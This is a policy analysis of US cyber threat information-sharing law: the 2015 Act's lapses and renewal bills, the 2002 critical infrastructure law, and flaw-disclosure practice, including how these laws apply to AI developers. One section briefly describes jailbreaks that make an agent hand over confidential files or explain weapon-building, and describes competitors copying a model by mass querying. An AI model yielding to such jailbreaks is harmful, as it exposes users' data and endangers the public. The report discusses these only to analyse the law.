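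The Act bars the president from designating the Pentagon, including the NSA, which it names specifically. The NSA can still see what companies report, because Homeland Security must automatically pass indicators from its real-time channel to several other departments, including the Pentagon. A company that reports to CISA therefore gets better protection from lawsuits but cannot count on keeping its report from the intelligence agencies.

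The limits on use also apply to the NSA. Keeping a flaw secret to break into someone else's computers does not naturally count as protecting computer systems, although officials might try to justify this as a response to a specific threat of serious harm.

### The 2002 law on critical infrastructure information

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 is a better fit for the list of essential systems. It covers non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure, including its ability to withstand an attack. Risk assessments, security tests and recovery plans can qualify. The utility's account of its control program and firewall would fit this description well. A list of product names alone would fit less well, so the utility should explain how losing each system would affect its service.

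The law sets several conditions:

- The information must concern critical infrastructure. A hospital or power company can meet this condition more easily than a firm that makes office software.
- The company must submit the information voluntarily. The law does not cover information that Homeland Security has used its legal powers to obtain, or that a company files to get a licence or permit.
- The information must go to the Department of Homeland Security, where CISA runs the programme. A reply that goes only to ONCD or the Treasury does not qualify.
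- The company must include a written statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the 2002 law. If it provides the information orally, it must follow up in writing soon afterwards.

If the company meets these conditions, officials must withhold the information from public records requests. If the company submitted it in good faith, neither the government nor anyone else may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Officials may use it to protect infrastructure, to investigate and prosecute crimes, and to inform Congress. An official who knowingly discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The 2015 Act, by contrast, only requires the government to have "appropriate sanctions" for officials who deliberately break the rules.

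The 2002 law does not stop anyone from suing a company for sharing information. It also protects only the submission itself. If the utility told CISA about a neglected firewall, a regulator or an injured customer could still seek the same facts from the utility's own records.

An ONCD official who wanted detailed answers in April could have asked companies to submit them to CISA under this law, and CISA could then have passed them to officials who needed them to protect infrastructure. Going through CISA would have taken longer than replying to an email, and companies outside the critical sectors would have needed another solution. But the companies with the most to lose from a leak, such as utilities and hospitals, are the most likely to qualify.

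### Where AI companies' information fits

Congress passed the 2015 Act years before AI models could carry out attacks. Whether it covers the information AI developers hold depends on how closely that information relates to a particular attack or flaw.

**Misuse of a model.** An attacker's instructions to a model can be indicators if they reveal how an attack works. The exploits and network searches in Anthropic's logs of the 2025 espionage campaign would fit the statutory definition. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice give a similar example without AI, in which a cloud company discovers that an attacker is renting its servers to attack others. The company may tell the government about the attacker's methods, and may name the victims if that would help officials warn them. The developer of a hosted model is in much the same position.

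A developer could not send complete conversation logs on this basis, because they would contain much that isn't needed to describe the attack. The Act also would not cover misuse unrelated to computer security, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon.

Whether the Act covers information about a jailbreak, which is a way to make a model ignore its safeguards, depends on what the jailbreak does. The Act defines a security control as something that protects a computer system or its data. A jailbreak that makes a company's AI agent hand over confidential files defeats such a control. One that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon is a doubtful case, because it puts other people at risk but may leave the developer's own systems unharmed.

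**Attempts to copy a model.** In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A competitor can do this without permission by sending a leading model large numbers of questions and collecting the replies, without breaking into the system that stores the model.

If the competitor used ordinary accounts and merely broke the terms of service, the developer would have trouble calling this a cybersecurity threat, because the law excludes activity whose only fault is a breach of consumer terms. The developer would have a stronger case if the competitor had a business contract, as many large customers do. Stolen passwords or an attempt to get around a technical block would also help its case, because they would make the activity look much more like unauthorised access.

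The answer also affects what developers can tell each other. They might want to compare suspicious accounts, since a group that one company bans can move to another. If the activity is not a cybersecurity threat, the antitrust exemption does not apply. Even if it is, the exemption does not cover exchanging customer lists, so the companies could share only what identifies the suspected copying.

A capability test score, which shows how well a model finds flaws, is probably not an indicator, because it describes a tool rather than an attack. If the test reveals a flaw in a real product, that flaw is an indicator. The 2002 law might cover some test results, since its definition includes potential attacks on critical infrastructure. A finding that a model can take over the controllers in a water plant would have a reasonable claim to protection, unlike a general programming score.

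Developers that give the government early access to their models may have to share much more than scores. They may face questions about how a model works, what data they trained it on and what their own safety tests found, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Act does not clearly provide the confidentiality that the June order calls for in such cases, so a developer would need to put it in an agreement.

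### Should Congress change the definitions?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the definitions unchanged. They concern what an attacker does to a system, whatever tools the attacker uses, so an exploit still counts as an indicator if an AI model wrote it. They also cover any attribute of software that could help defeat a security control, and they end with a general category for other attributes of a threat.

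Industrial equipment shows how broadly the law's existing definitions can apply. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the definitions do not explicitly capture the technology that controls machinery in places such as dams and pipelines. But the statutory definition of an information system names industrial control systems, and the departments have published a long series of examples of what operators of those systems may share. They could publish similar examples for AI developers without waiting for Congress.

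They had not done so by March, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the case for new legislation. Its paper *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) says the departments' latest guidance, from November 2025, did not mention AI. The paper accepts that the Act may already cover some AI-related sharing, but argues that uncertainty about the rest discourages companies from cooperating. Michael Daniel, one of its three authors, has experience of the problem and a stake in how it is solved, because he runs an organisation through which security companies share threat intelligence.

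CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect the sharing of information about distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions and coordinated attempts to extract a model's abilities. It also suggests adding defensive techniques and procedures, which seems largely unnecessary because the definition of a defensive measure already includes both words.

The Congressional Research Service says Congress could either add new methods of attack and defence to the definitions or make the language more general. A specific list would be clearer for companies today, but it could soon be out of date, and courts might infer that Congress meant to exclude anything not listed. General language would last longer but leave companies with more of the uncertainty that CNAS wants to remove. The law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (CISA here means the Act, not the agency) cites the narrow scope of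 shareable information as one reason companies have made little use of the law.

Better guidance would probably be enough for attacks carried out with a model, since the statutory text already fits them. It would not be enough for distillation through ordinary accounts, because the departments cannot remove an exclusion that Congress wrote into the Act. If Congress wants developers to be able to share this information, it will have to amend the Act.

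It would also have to consider the developers' customers. A university laboratory that sends a model thousands of similar questions for research could look like a competitor trying to copy the model. If one developer wrongly reported the laboratory to the others, the laboratory could lose access to several leading models at once, and liability protection could prevent it from suing over the report.

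## Does legal protection change how much companies share?

Legal protection probably changes sharing less than supporters of the 2015 Act predicted, at least over a few weeks. Congress has let the Act lapse twice since September 2025. During the first, longer lapse, companies that already shared information mostly kept sharing it, although some became less willing to share with the federal government. Nobody appears to have measured the effect across the economy. The government's automated sharing system lost about two-thirds of its users even while the Act was fully in force.

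### Two lapses and three extensions

Congress limited the Act to ten years because some of its powers caused concern at the time, according to Lawfare (2025). Since that term ended, Congress has renewed the Act only for months at a time, in government funding bills. The lapse dates below come from CISA's guidance, as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Many writers call the Act "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with CISA, the agency.

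| Period | In force? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Until 30 September 2025 | Yes | The original ten-year term ended. |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | No | The government shut down. The bill that reopened it also restored the Act. |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Yes | First extension |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | No | Congress had not settled a bill to fund Homeland Security. |
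| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Yes | Second extension |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Yes | Third extension, in a September funding bill |

On 8 December the House introduced a bill that would extend the Act again and fund the government until 19 March 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). Congress had not yet passed it.

Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but it is less clear whether the Act covers information they shared during one. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to 30 September 2025. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* reports that the renewal only changed the expiry date in the statute. A court could read the amended text as keeping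 the Act in force without a break, which would support Wiley Rein's view. But CISA's guidance still treats the Act as having lapsed twice, and Congress has not passed a bill that would have expressly covered the first lapse. A company sued over a warning it sent in October 2025 would have a reasonable argument that the Act protects it, but could not be sure of winning.

Companies did not know in October 2025 whether the courts would treat them as protected, so their behaviour that month is some evidence of what they do without the Act.

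### What people predicted and what they saw

CNAS quotes a legislative staffer who expected the flow of threat information to fall by "maybe" 80 to 90 percent if legal protection expired, without explaining the basis for that figure. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance was more cautious, telling Cybersecurity Dive in autumn 2025 that some companies would suspend some sharing with the government. He said collaboration would continue, but probably at a lower level and with more human oversight. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable expected more lawyers to get involved and new agreements to take longer.

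About a month into the first lapse, Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, said sharing between government and industry was "holding steady". He credited working relationships and operational need, according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He was more worried about the period after the shutdown, when the agency would begin longer conversations with security vendors.

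Sharing among members of Health-ISAC, the health industry's sharing centre, had been growing for years, and its chief security officer, Errol Weiss, saw almost no effect from the lapse of the CISA 2015 law. But he said organisations had become less willing to share with the federal government, and that less information seemed to be coming back from the FBI, Homeland Security and CISA. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, he attributed the drop in government information to several causes, including the law's lapse and staff cuts that had removed officials whom security specialists knew and trusted.

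A year later, Daniel told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the Act's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

Andersen and Daniel both wanted Congress to renew the Act, so they had little reason to play down the harm from its absence. This makes their accounts more credible, although Andersen also credited his own agency's reputation. Neither gave figures, and both would have had trouble noticing a company that never joined or one that withheld a single sensitive report.

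The staffer's estimate looks far too high for a six-week lapse, but the lapse does not show what would happen if the Act expired for good, because companies had reason to expect a renewal and senators had introduced a bill to protect them retroactively. Daniel's later remark does not show this either. The Act had been in force for almost all of 2026 by then, so he was mostly describing the effect of uncertainty.

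The first lapse also coincided with the government shutdown. If a hospital sent fewer warnings to federal officials that October, the reason could have been fear of lawsuits, or that the officials it usually dealt with were furloughed. The second lapse lasted only from a Saturday to the following Tuesday, which was too short to show much.

There is somewhat stronger evidence that sharing slowed, which a simple count of reports would not show. In October 2025, Schwartz said that lawyers were "slowly being reinserted" into the process, according to Inside Cybersecurity. He recalled that before 2015, companies' legal reviews often took so long that information was out of date when the government received it. CNAS (2026) concluded in May that sharing "did not collapse, but uncertainty slowed it", based partly on Weiss's account.

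### Why companies could carry on

The Act's expiry did not make sharing illegal, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* explains. Many privacy laws also let companies disclose personal data to prevent or investigate attacks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) lists exceptions for this purpose in most of the broad state privacy laws, the federal law on stored communications and the privacy rules for banks.

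Suppose a retailer wanted to send other retailers an attacker's internet address in October 2025. Some state laws treat such an address as personal data. Virginia's law has a broad exception for preventing and responding to security incidents, which would probably cover the retailer. California's exception covers only disclosures to law enforcement agencies. Because the Act was not in force, a lawyer might have had to check the law of every state involved. The Act would have given the retailer a single federal permission that overrides these differences.

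This work has grown since Congress passed the Act. By October 2025, 22 states had adopted broad privacy laws, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies to suspend any sharing that might break a law unless an exception applied. It also suggested removing personal data where possible, which reduces the risk whether or not the Act is in force.

Some industry sharing centres protect their members through agreements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*. A company already covered by such an agreement can keep sharing with little extra effort, but a newcomer's lawyers have to examine the terms first. That could explain why Daniel saw little change among existing participants and more hesitation among newcomers. This difference matters for AI policy because many AI developers have only recently begun to share threat information,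 and they hold some of the evidence that governments most want.

Weiss also pointed to a gap in the Act's coverage and wanted Congress to protect information about incidents more explicitly. Company lawyers worry that customers could use a detailed account of a break-in against the company in a class action. A company that withheld such accounts while the Act was in force would not have changed its behaviour when the Act lapsed.

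### The automated system lost users under the Act

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing system passes threat indicators and defensive measures directly between participants' computers. It is free, and companies that used it had the Act's protections throughout the period in the table below. The figures come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General, 2025).

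| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
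| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general found that CISA had not done enough to attract new participants. An earlier review had recommended a strategy to recruit and retain them, and CISA had not finished carrying it out.

Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to be the main reason participants left. Federal agencies do not face the legal risks that the Act removes for companies, yet they left at the same rate as other participants. The inspector general's office asked 135 participants for their views, but only ten replied. All ten were private organisations, and they found the system useful. Satisfied users are more likely to stay and to answer a survey, so these replies are weak evidence of why others left.

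These figures show that legal protection was not enough to keep participants in the system. They end in 2024, before the protection first lapsed, so they cannot show whether more participants would have left without it. They also don't cover all sharing, because some participants are industry centres that serve many companies, and companies that left the system may have continued to share through them. The system mainly distributes indicators from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it is a poor guide to how much companies contribute.

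### Why more indicators do not mean better protection

In 2022 the number of indicators fell by 92 percent, but the number of participants fell by only 10 percent. Most of the drop in indicators occurred because one federal participant that had supplied about 9 million of them stopped taking part. In 2024 the number of indicators rose almost tenfold, mostly because a private security platform joined. The platform supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all users and 83 percent of those in the collection for federal agencies.

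Neither change shows how well the system protected anyone. A single report of an unpatched flaw in a popular program could be far more useful than a million internet addresses that attackers have abandoned or that the recipients' security software already blocks.

IT-ISAC, the technology industry's sharing centre, describes a case in which several companies reported similar suspicious activity. One member investigated and found a bank-transfer fraud campaign affecting companies in several industries. IT-ISAC then worked with other sharing centres to notify the affected companies. The original reports might have added only a few indicators to a yearly total, but they led to warnings for companies that had not known about the campaign.

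The value of a warning also depends on who receives it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official now at the security firm Halcyon, told Bloomberg Government that small hospitals and companies benefit most, because they cannot afford every security tool on the market. A large bank might already have bought the same information. Measuring how soon warnings arrive and how many recipients act on them would be more useful than counting indicators, but it is harder.

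### The case for a long renewal

On 1 November 2026, 35 business groups sent congressional negotiators a letter asking them to renew the Act for ten years as part of the annual defence bill. The Business Roundtable led the letter, whose other signatories included the Chamber of Commerce and groups representing aviation, telecommunications and technology companies. They argued that defenders had to share information faster because AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. That speed "depends on the legal certainty CISA 2015 provides", they wrote (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

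These groups know their members' legal concerns well, but their members would benefit from protection against lawsuits even if it did not lead them to share more. The first lapse supports a more modest version of their argument, that sharing continues without the Act but lawyers slow some of it down.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reached a similar conclusion about legal uncertainty in *AI and Cybersecurity* (20 November 2026). GAO staff reviewed research, interviewed officials and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. Several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and better sharing of threat information is one of the report's 16 policy options.

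According to Bureaucracy Times, GAO's experts thought uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to volunteer information about AI tools. The policy options include long-term liability protection. GAO did not mention that the existing Act would expire three weeks later. The experts' view is informed opinion and fits Daniel's impression that uncertainty discourages newcomers, but GAO did not measure how much more companies would share if they had that protection.

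### The rival bills

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to renew the Act until 2035:

- **Without changes.** Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, want to extend the Act as it stands. The Trump administration also supports a ten-year renewal without changes.
- **With retroactive protection.** A second bill from Peters would also cover what companies shared during the first lapse. It would rename the law the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act, which would make it harder to confuse with the agency.
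- **With changes for AI.** A bill from Representative Andrew Garbarino would let companies use AI to remove personal information before they share. It would also extend some legal protections to the use of AI for cybersecurity and increase CISA's outreach to rural infrastructure operators. The House Homeland Security Committee approved it unanimously in September 2025, but the full House had not voted on it by October 2026.
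- **Through the defence bill.** The House included a ten-year extension in the version it passed in July 2026. The Senate version has none.

A long renewal would give companies more certainty but remove a deadline that might prompt Congress to update the Act. Daniel suggests renewing the Act unchanged for a medium term, then using the time to add AI-related information such as signs of distillation. In May, CNAS preferred a much longer or permanent renewal, with amendments when necessary. It argued that the existing approach had produced repeated lapses without reform.

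### Senator Paul's condition

Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants Congress to bar federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that his amendment would stop the government from "sending the FBI to Twitter headquarters" or threatening Facebook. He particularly objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election.

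Paul worries that officials can suppress lawful speech without formally ordering anyone to remove it. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as a threat. He also has a practical reason to attach his amendment to this Act. The administration and industry badly want the Act renewed, while a separate bill on speech might never get a vote.

Peters has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the agency. Congress created CISA under a different law in 2018, and the Act's expiry does not affect the agency's core powers, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. The Act concerns technical information about attacks and flaws, so it gives officials no authority to ask a platform to remove a political post, and letting it lapse would not stop them from asking. The Biden administration denied that the agency's work had restricted free speech and said the work had ended.

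The reply is persuasive about what the Act does, but it does not settle whether Congress should restrict officials' contacts with platforms. The two subjects overlap in one way, because the agency Paul distrusts runs the main channel through which companies report threats. But Congress could address his concern equally well in a separate law that limits what officials may ask platforms to do. CNAS says Paul has also sought to remove the Act's liability protections, a change that would directly affect companies that share data.

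Paul is due to give up the chairmanship when Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. Matishak expects Paul's successor to be Maggie Hassan, who co-sponsored Peters's bill to renew the Act without changes. Paul would no longer control the committee's agenda, but he could still object if senators tried to pass a renewal by a quick voice vote, as he did when Peters tried this in 2025.

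## What limits do companies and civil liberties groups want on shared information?

Companies want officials to explain why they need information, keep it secure and share useful information in return. They also don't want regulators to use the information against them, or intelligence agencies to use reported flaws to break into other people's computers. Civil liberties groups also worry about spying, but they distrust secrecy and want the public to know more about private agreements between companies and officials. The 2015 Act already meets some of these demands for cyber threat indicators. It meets few of them for other information that US officials now request, such as lists of essential systems and access to unreleased models.

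### A stated purpose for each request

In April, some companies were uncomfortable answering questions from the Office of the National Cyber Director without a clear justification for them. A company that knows the purpose of a request can also share less information. If officials want to know how many hospitals run a faulty program, a hospital can answer yes or no without sending its network diagram.

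Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, who testified at the same June House hearing as Joyce, wanted channels for AI threats to carry information that people can act on, so that important warnings do not get lost among technical details.

Officials cannot always fully explain why they want information. If they asked every power company about one brand of controller, they would reveal that they suspected a problem with it, and a leak could alert attackers. They also may not know in advance which answers will matter. But they could still state a general purpose, name the offices that will read the answers, and ask the companies again before using the answers for anything else. If the full reason is classified, they could explain it to a company employee with a security clearance.

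A stated purpose would also help a bank that wants early access to a powerful model, because the bank would know why officials were making requests and when those requests would end. However, companies have limited power to insist on terms. Wilson Sonsini points out that the president can still demand information about commercial technology that affects national security. The Biden administration did this with AI developers under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry.

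### No use by regulators

A company may worry that if it describes its own failings to one agency, another will use the description to penalise it. Errol Weiss of Health-ISAC wants the government to address "the legal exposures that often prevent companies from sharing information" about sensitive incidents, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. The 2015 Act restricts how regulators may use indicators, but most of a company's account of why it took six months to install a patch would not count as an indicator.

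A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation that became public in October 2026 illustrates the concern. The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

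There is no sign that the investigation began because of information that companies had shared with the government. The FTC used its ordinary power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. But other officials also want AI developers to discuss safety incidents and safeguards voluntarily. A developer may wonder whether the FTC will read what it tells CISA about a failed safeguard.

A complete ban on regulators using shared information would protect companies too much. A company that had ignored a dangerous flaw for years could report it to CISA and then claim that no regulator may pursue it. Congress could instead bar regulators from receiving or using the report but let them demand the same facts under their own powers. The FTC could have issued its subpoenas under such a rule.

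Tips between agencies would be harder to control, because a CISA analyst could advise a regulator to ask a company about its firewall without showing the regulator the company's report. Companies would want the rule to forbid such tips. Officials would probably want an exception for dangers to life, such as a hospital that knowingly leaves patients' equipment open to attack.

### No use of shared flaws for spying or attack

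A software maker that reports a flaw wants the government to help fix it, but an intelligence agency might prefer to leave the flaw open and use it to enter a foreign network. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the government to commit fully to disclosing flaws and helping to fix them. Matthew Guariglia, its senior policy analyst, told the June hearing that AI "decisively tilts the scales in favor of disclosure".

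The NSA's role in the clearinghouse makes the question more pressing, because the agency both protects US systems and spies on foreign ones. Steptoe lists the NSA director as a member of the clearinghouse, while Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* describes the director only as someone the Treasury must consult. Either way, the agency has a say in how the clearinghouse works. The 2015 Act limits what the NSA may do with indicators that companies share, but those limits don't cover flaws that the government finds itself.

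#### How officials decide whether to keep a flaw

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" here means the agencies' competing interests. The process was itself classified until the White House published a charter for it in 2017. The National Security Council oversees it, according to Defense Daily's *White House Releases Charter Detailing Software Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Under the charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), a decision normally works as follows:

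1. An agency learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known. It submits the flaw to the NSA, which handles the paperwork for the process, and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The NSA notifies the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether the flaw affects their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
3. If they disagree and cannot settle the matter, a board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, but also from departments such as the Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security.
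4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

The agencies consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw and how much damage they could do with it. They weigh these risks against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. Outsiders can't see how the board weighs these factors in a particular case.

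The charter also has exceptions for agreements with partners and sensitive operations, which can restrict what the government discloses. The details of these exceptions are classified. Another exception favours companies by keeping flaws out of the process if they come from security researchers or incident response and officials intend to disclose them quickly. An ordinary report through VINCE should therefore go to the maker without a debate about the flaw's value to spies. However, the clearinghouse also looks for flaws itself, and officials do not appear to have explained publicly which rule applies to those.

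#### Why a pool of AI-discovered flaws raises the stakes

An unclassified report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence says that agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal 2023, including ten that they had kept secret in earlier years. It does not say how many flaws they still kept. By early November 2026, Anthropic alone had reported about 130 times that many flaws to open-source maintainers. The two figures count different things, and many of Anthropic's findings would be of little interest to spies, but even a small fraction of that many flaws could overwhelm a board that debates them one at a time. If the clearinghouse found 1,000 flaws in a month and agencies wanted to keep 2 percent of them, the board would have 20 disputes to settle.

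In a May letter to ONCD, published by Rep. Latta's office, 35 House members asked whether the process needed to change for this reason. The security company Rapid7 has called for updates to the process.

A collection of unpatched flaws is also more tempting to exploit than a single flaw, because an agency with access to it could look for chains of flaws across several companies' products, just as a defender could. If the agency then lost control of its exploits, other people could use them in attacks.

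EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows, leaked in 2017, and attackers soon used it in WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals in Britain. Guariglia also points to EpMe, an NSA tool that Chinese hackers copied in 2014 and used for years. He argues that such cases will become more common because AI makes it easier for others to find the same flaw. The more likely others are to find a flaw soon, the stronger the case for fixing it promptly instead of keeping it secret.

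The government's best reply is that agencies sometimes need undisclosed flaws to watch terrorists or hostile states, and that those states will not disclose the flaws they know about in return. A flaw may be useful for a single operation even if someone else finds it within weeks. Guariglia gives examples of flaws being rediscovered but does not show how often this happens, so his argument does not prove that the government should disclose every flaw. EternalBlue also supports his second recommendation, that the government should help users install updates faster, because Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry.

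As a compromise, agencies could keep using the Vulnerabilities Equities Process for flaws their own staff find, but be barred from exploiting any flaw that reached them through the clearinghouse. An agency might then claim that it already knew about a reported flaw, so an inspector general could require it to register a digital fingerprint of each flaw it holds, much as Anthropic does with its findings. A fingerprint dated before the company's report would support the agency's claim without revealing the flaw.

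The government would lose some opportunities under this rule. But companies would have a good reason to report, because they would not have to wonder whether they were helping someone attack their own customers.

### Restricted onward sharing

A company may trust the agency it reports to but not everyone the agency shares the information with. Meserole wants clear guidance on how officials handle sensitive information that companies volunteer, including when officials might have to make it public. He also wants guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law.

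The House members who wrote to ONCD wanted officials to share sensitive details about which systems depend on which software only with vetted recipients who need them.

CISA's automated sharing system has long withheld the identity of an indicator's supplier from other participants unless the supplier agrees to share it, according to CISA's *Information Sharing and Awareness*. This helps a bank that wants to warn others without revealing that it was attacked. But CISA still knows who the supplier is, and other participants may be able to guess. For example, if only one company runs a particular payment system, a warning about that system identifies the company.

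Officials have a strong argument against having to ask permission every time they pass on a company's information, because an attacker may reach a water utility before the company replies. Security teams already have a partial solution in the Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used set of labels. Red information is only for the named recipients, amber is for people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, green is for the wider security community, and clear is for anyone. The labels are not legally binding, but an agency could promise to follow them except in emergencies.

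A company could then mark an attacker's internet address green and the description of its own network red. The agency could send out the address at once, without the company's name.

### Secure storage and deletion

AI developers could lose a lot if the government failed to protect what they share with it. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises developers, considers strong safeguards for early model access critical because the models are both trade secrets and technologies with national security implications. Cooley, another such firm, advises developers to make sure their own procedures can accommodate government access.

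Companies have recent reasons to worry about the security of government computer systems. In October 2026 a leak exposed contact details and sensitive job information about Homeland Security staff, and the FBI removed a contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach, Nextgov/FCW reported. Neither incident is known to have exposed companies' reports of flaws, but companies must report to Homeland Security to get the 2015 Act's full protection.

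A company might reasonably want officials to delete everything it shared once a patch is out. Officials have reasons to keep some of it, because old reports help analysts recognise duplicates and chains of flaws, and federal law restricts the destruction of government records. But analysts usually have no long-term need for the most dangerous parts, so an agency could delete exploit code and customer logs after a fixed period and keep a short record of the flaw, its severity and the date of the repair.

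Information is safest if officials never store it. The June order refers to "access" to a model, which need not mean a copy on a government computer. Officials could test the model on the developer's own systems, under conditions that stop the developer from seeing the classified questions. This would be difficult because the developer controls the computers that process the questions. But a copy on a government computer would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service that broke in.

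### Useful information in return

Companies also want sharing to go in both directions, a request they repeated in their August open letter. When the government closed its main advisory council in 2025, many infrastructure operators lost threat intelligence and security support they had relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

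Governments can give companies useful information without revealing secrets. For example, a company that reports a flaw would benefit from knowing whether officials already knew about it, whether anyone was exploiting it and what happened to the report. Without an answer, the company's security staff may struggle to persuade their lawyers to approve the next report.

Officials may know about an attack only because they have secretly entered the attacker's network, and a detailed warning could reveal this. Intelligence agencies' standard solution is to write a version of the report that leaves out how they learned the facts. A hospital, for example, can still block an attacker's address without knowing who discovered it. Officials also have to avoid giving one company an advantage over its competitors, which they can do by sending the same warning to every company that uses the affected product.

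### The closure of a confidential forum

Besides exchanging written reports, companies and officials talked in groups for almost two decades under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) established CIPAC in March 2006 and exempted it from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to DHS's *Notice of the Renewal of the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2023).

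That law normally requires groups that advise the government to announce their meetings, balance their membership and keep public records. The exemption let officials meet privately and at short notice with the 16 councils that represent sectors such as energy and water, according to a former CISA official's opinion article in CyberScoop. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* adds that the exemption did not shield CIPAC's records from freedom of information requests, although many people think it did.

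DHS terminated the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. The administration gave little explanation beyond vague statements that CIPAC was not flexible enough for modern threats, Smart Cities Dive reports. Several industry representatives said their sectors then stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. The oil and natural gas industry stopped giving officials the findings of its cyber working group until DHS restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Other forums survived, including one at the NSA, but a former CISA official says none replaced the regular discussions held under CIPAC.

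When Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, the government therefore had not replaced the forum where whole industries could have discussed it privately with officials. In May, when there was still no replacement, the ten trade associations asked for regular cross-sector meetings.

#### What replaced it

On 1 July 2026 DHS established the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. It has councils for individual sectors, industries that span several sectors, problems that affect many sectors, and regions. DHS created it for two years and can renew it. BSA, a software trade group, praised ANCHOR-CI for strengthening trusted collaboration.

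DHS exempted ANCHOR-CI from the same open-meetings law, but sources disagree about whether it protects companies as well as CIPAC did. FDD says the new body preserves CIPAC's legal protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* says ANCHOR-CI omits the liability protections that companies valued most, which let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. According to Paubox, an email security company, Adrienne Lotto of the American Public Power Association told Congress that CIPAC's liability protections were critical to open dialogue.

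They may disagree partly because they mean different things by "legal protection". The exemption DHS cited for CIPAC in 2023 came from a law about public access to advisory bodies, not lawsuits or fines. Private meetings made it less likely that opponents would hear something they could use against a company, which may have felt like protection from liability. If so, companies lost less legal protection than they think, but the loss still affected how freely they talked.

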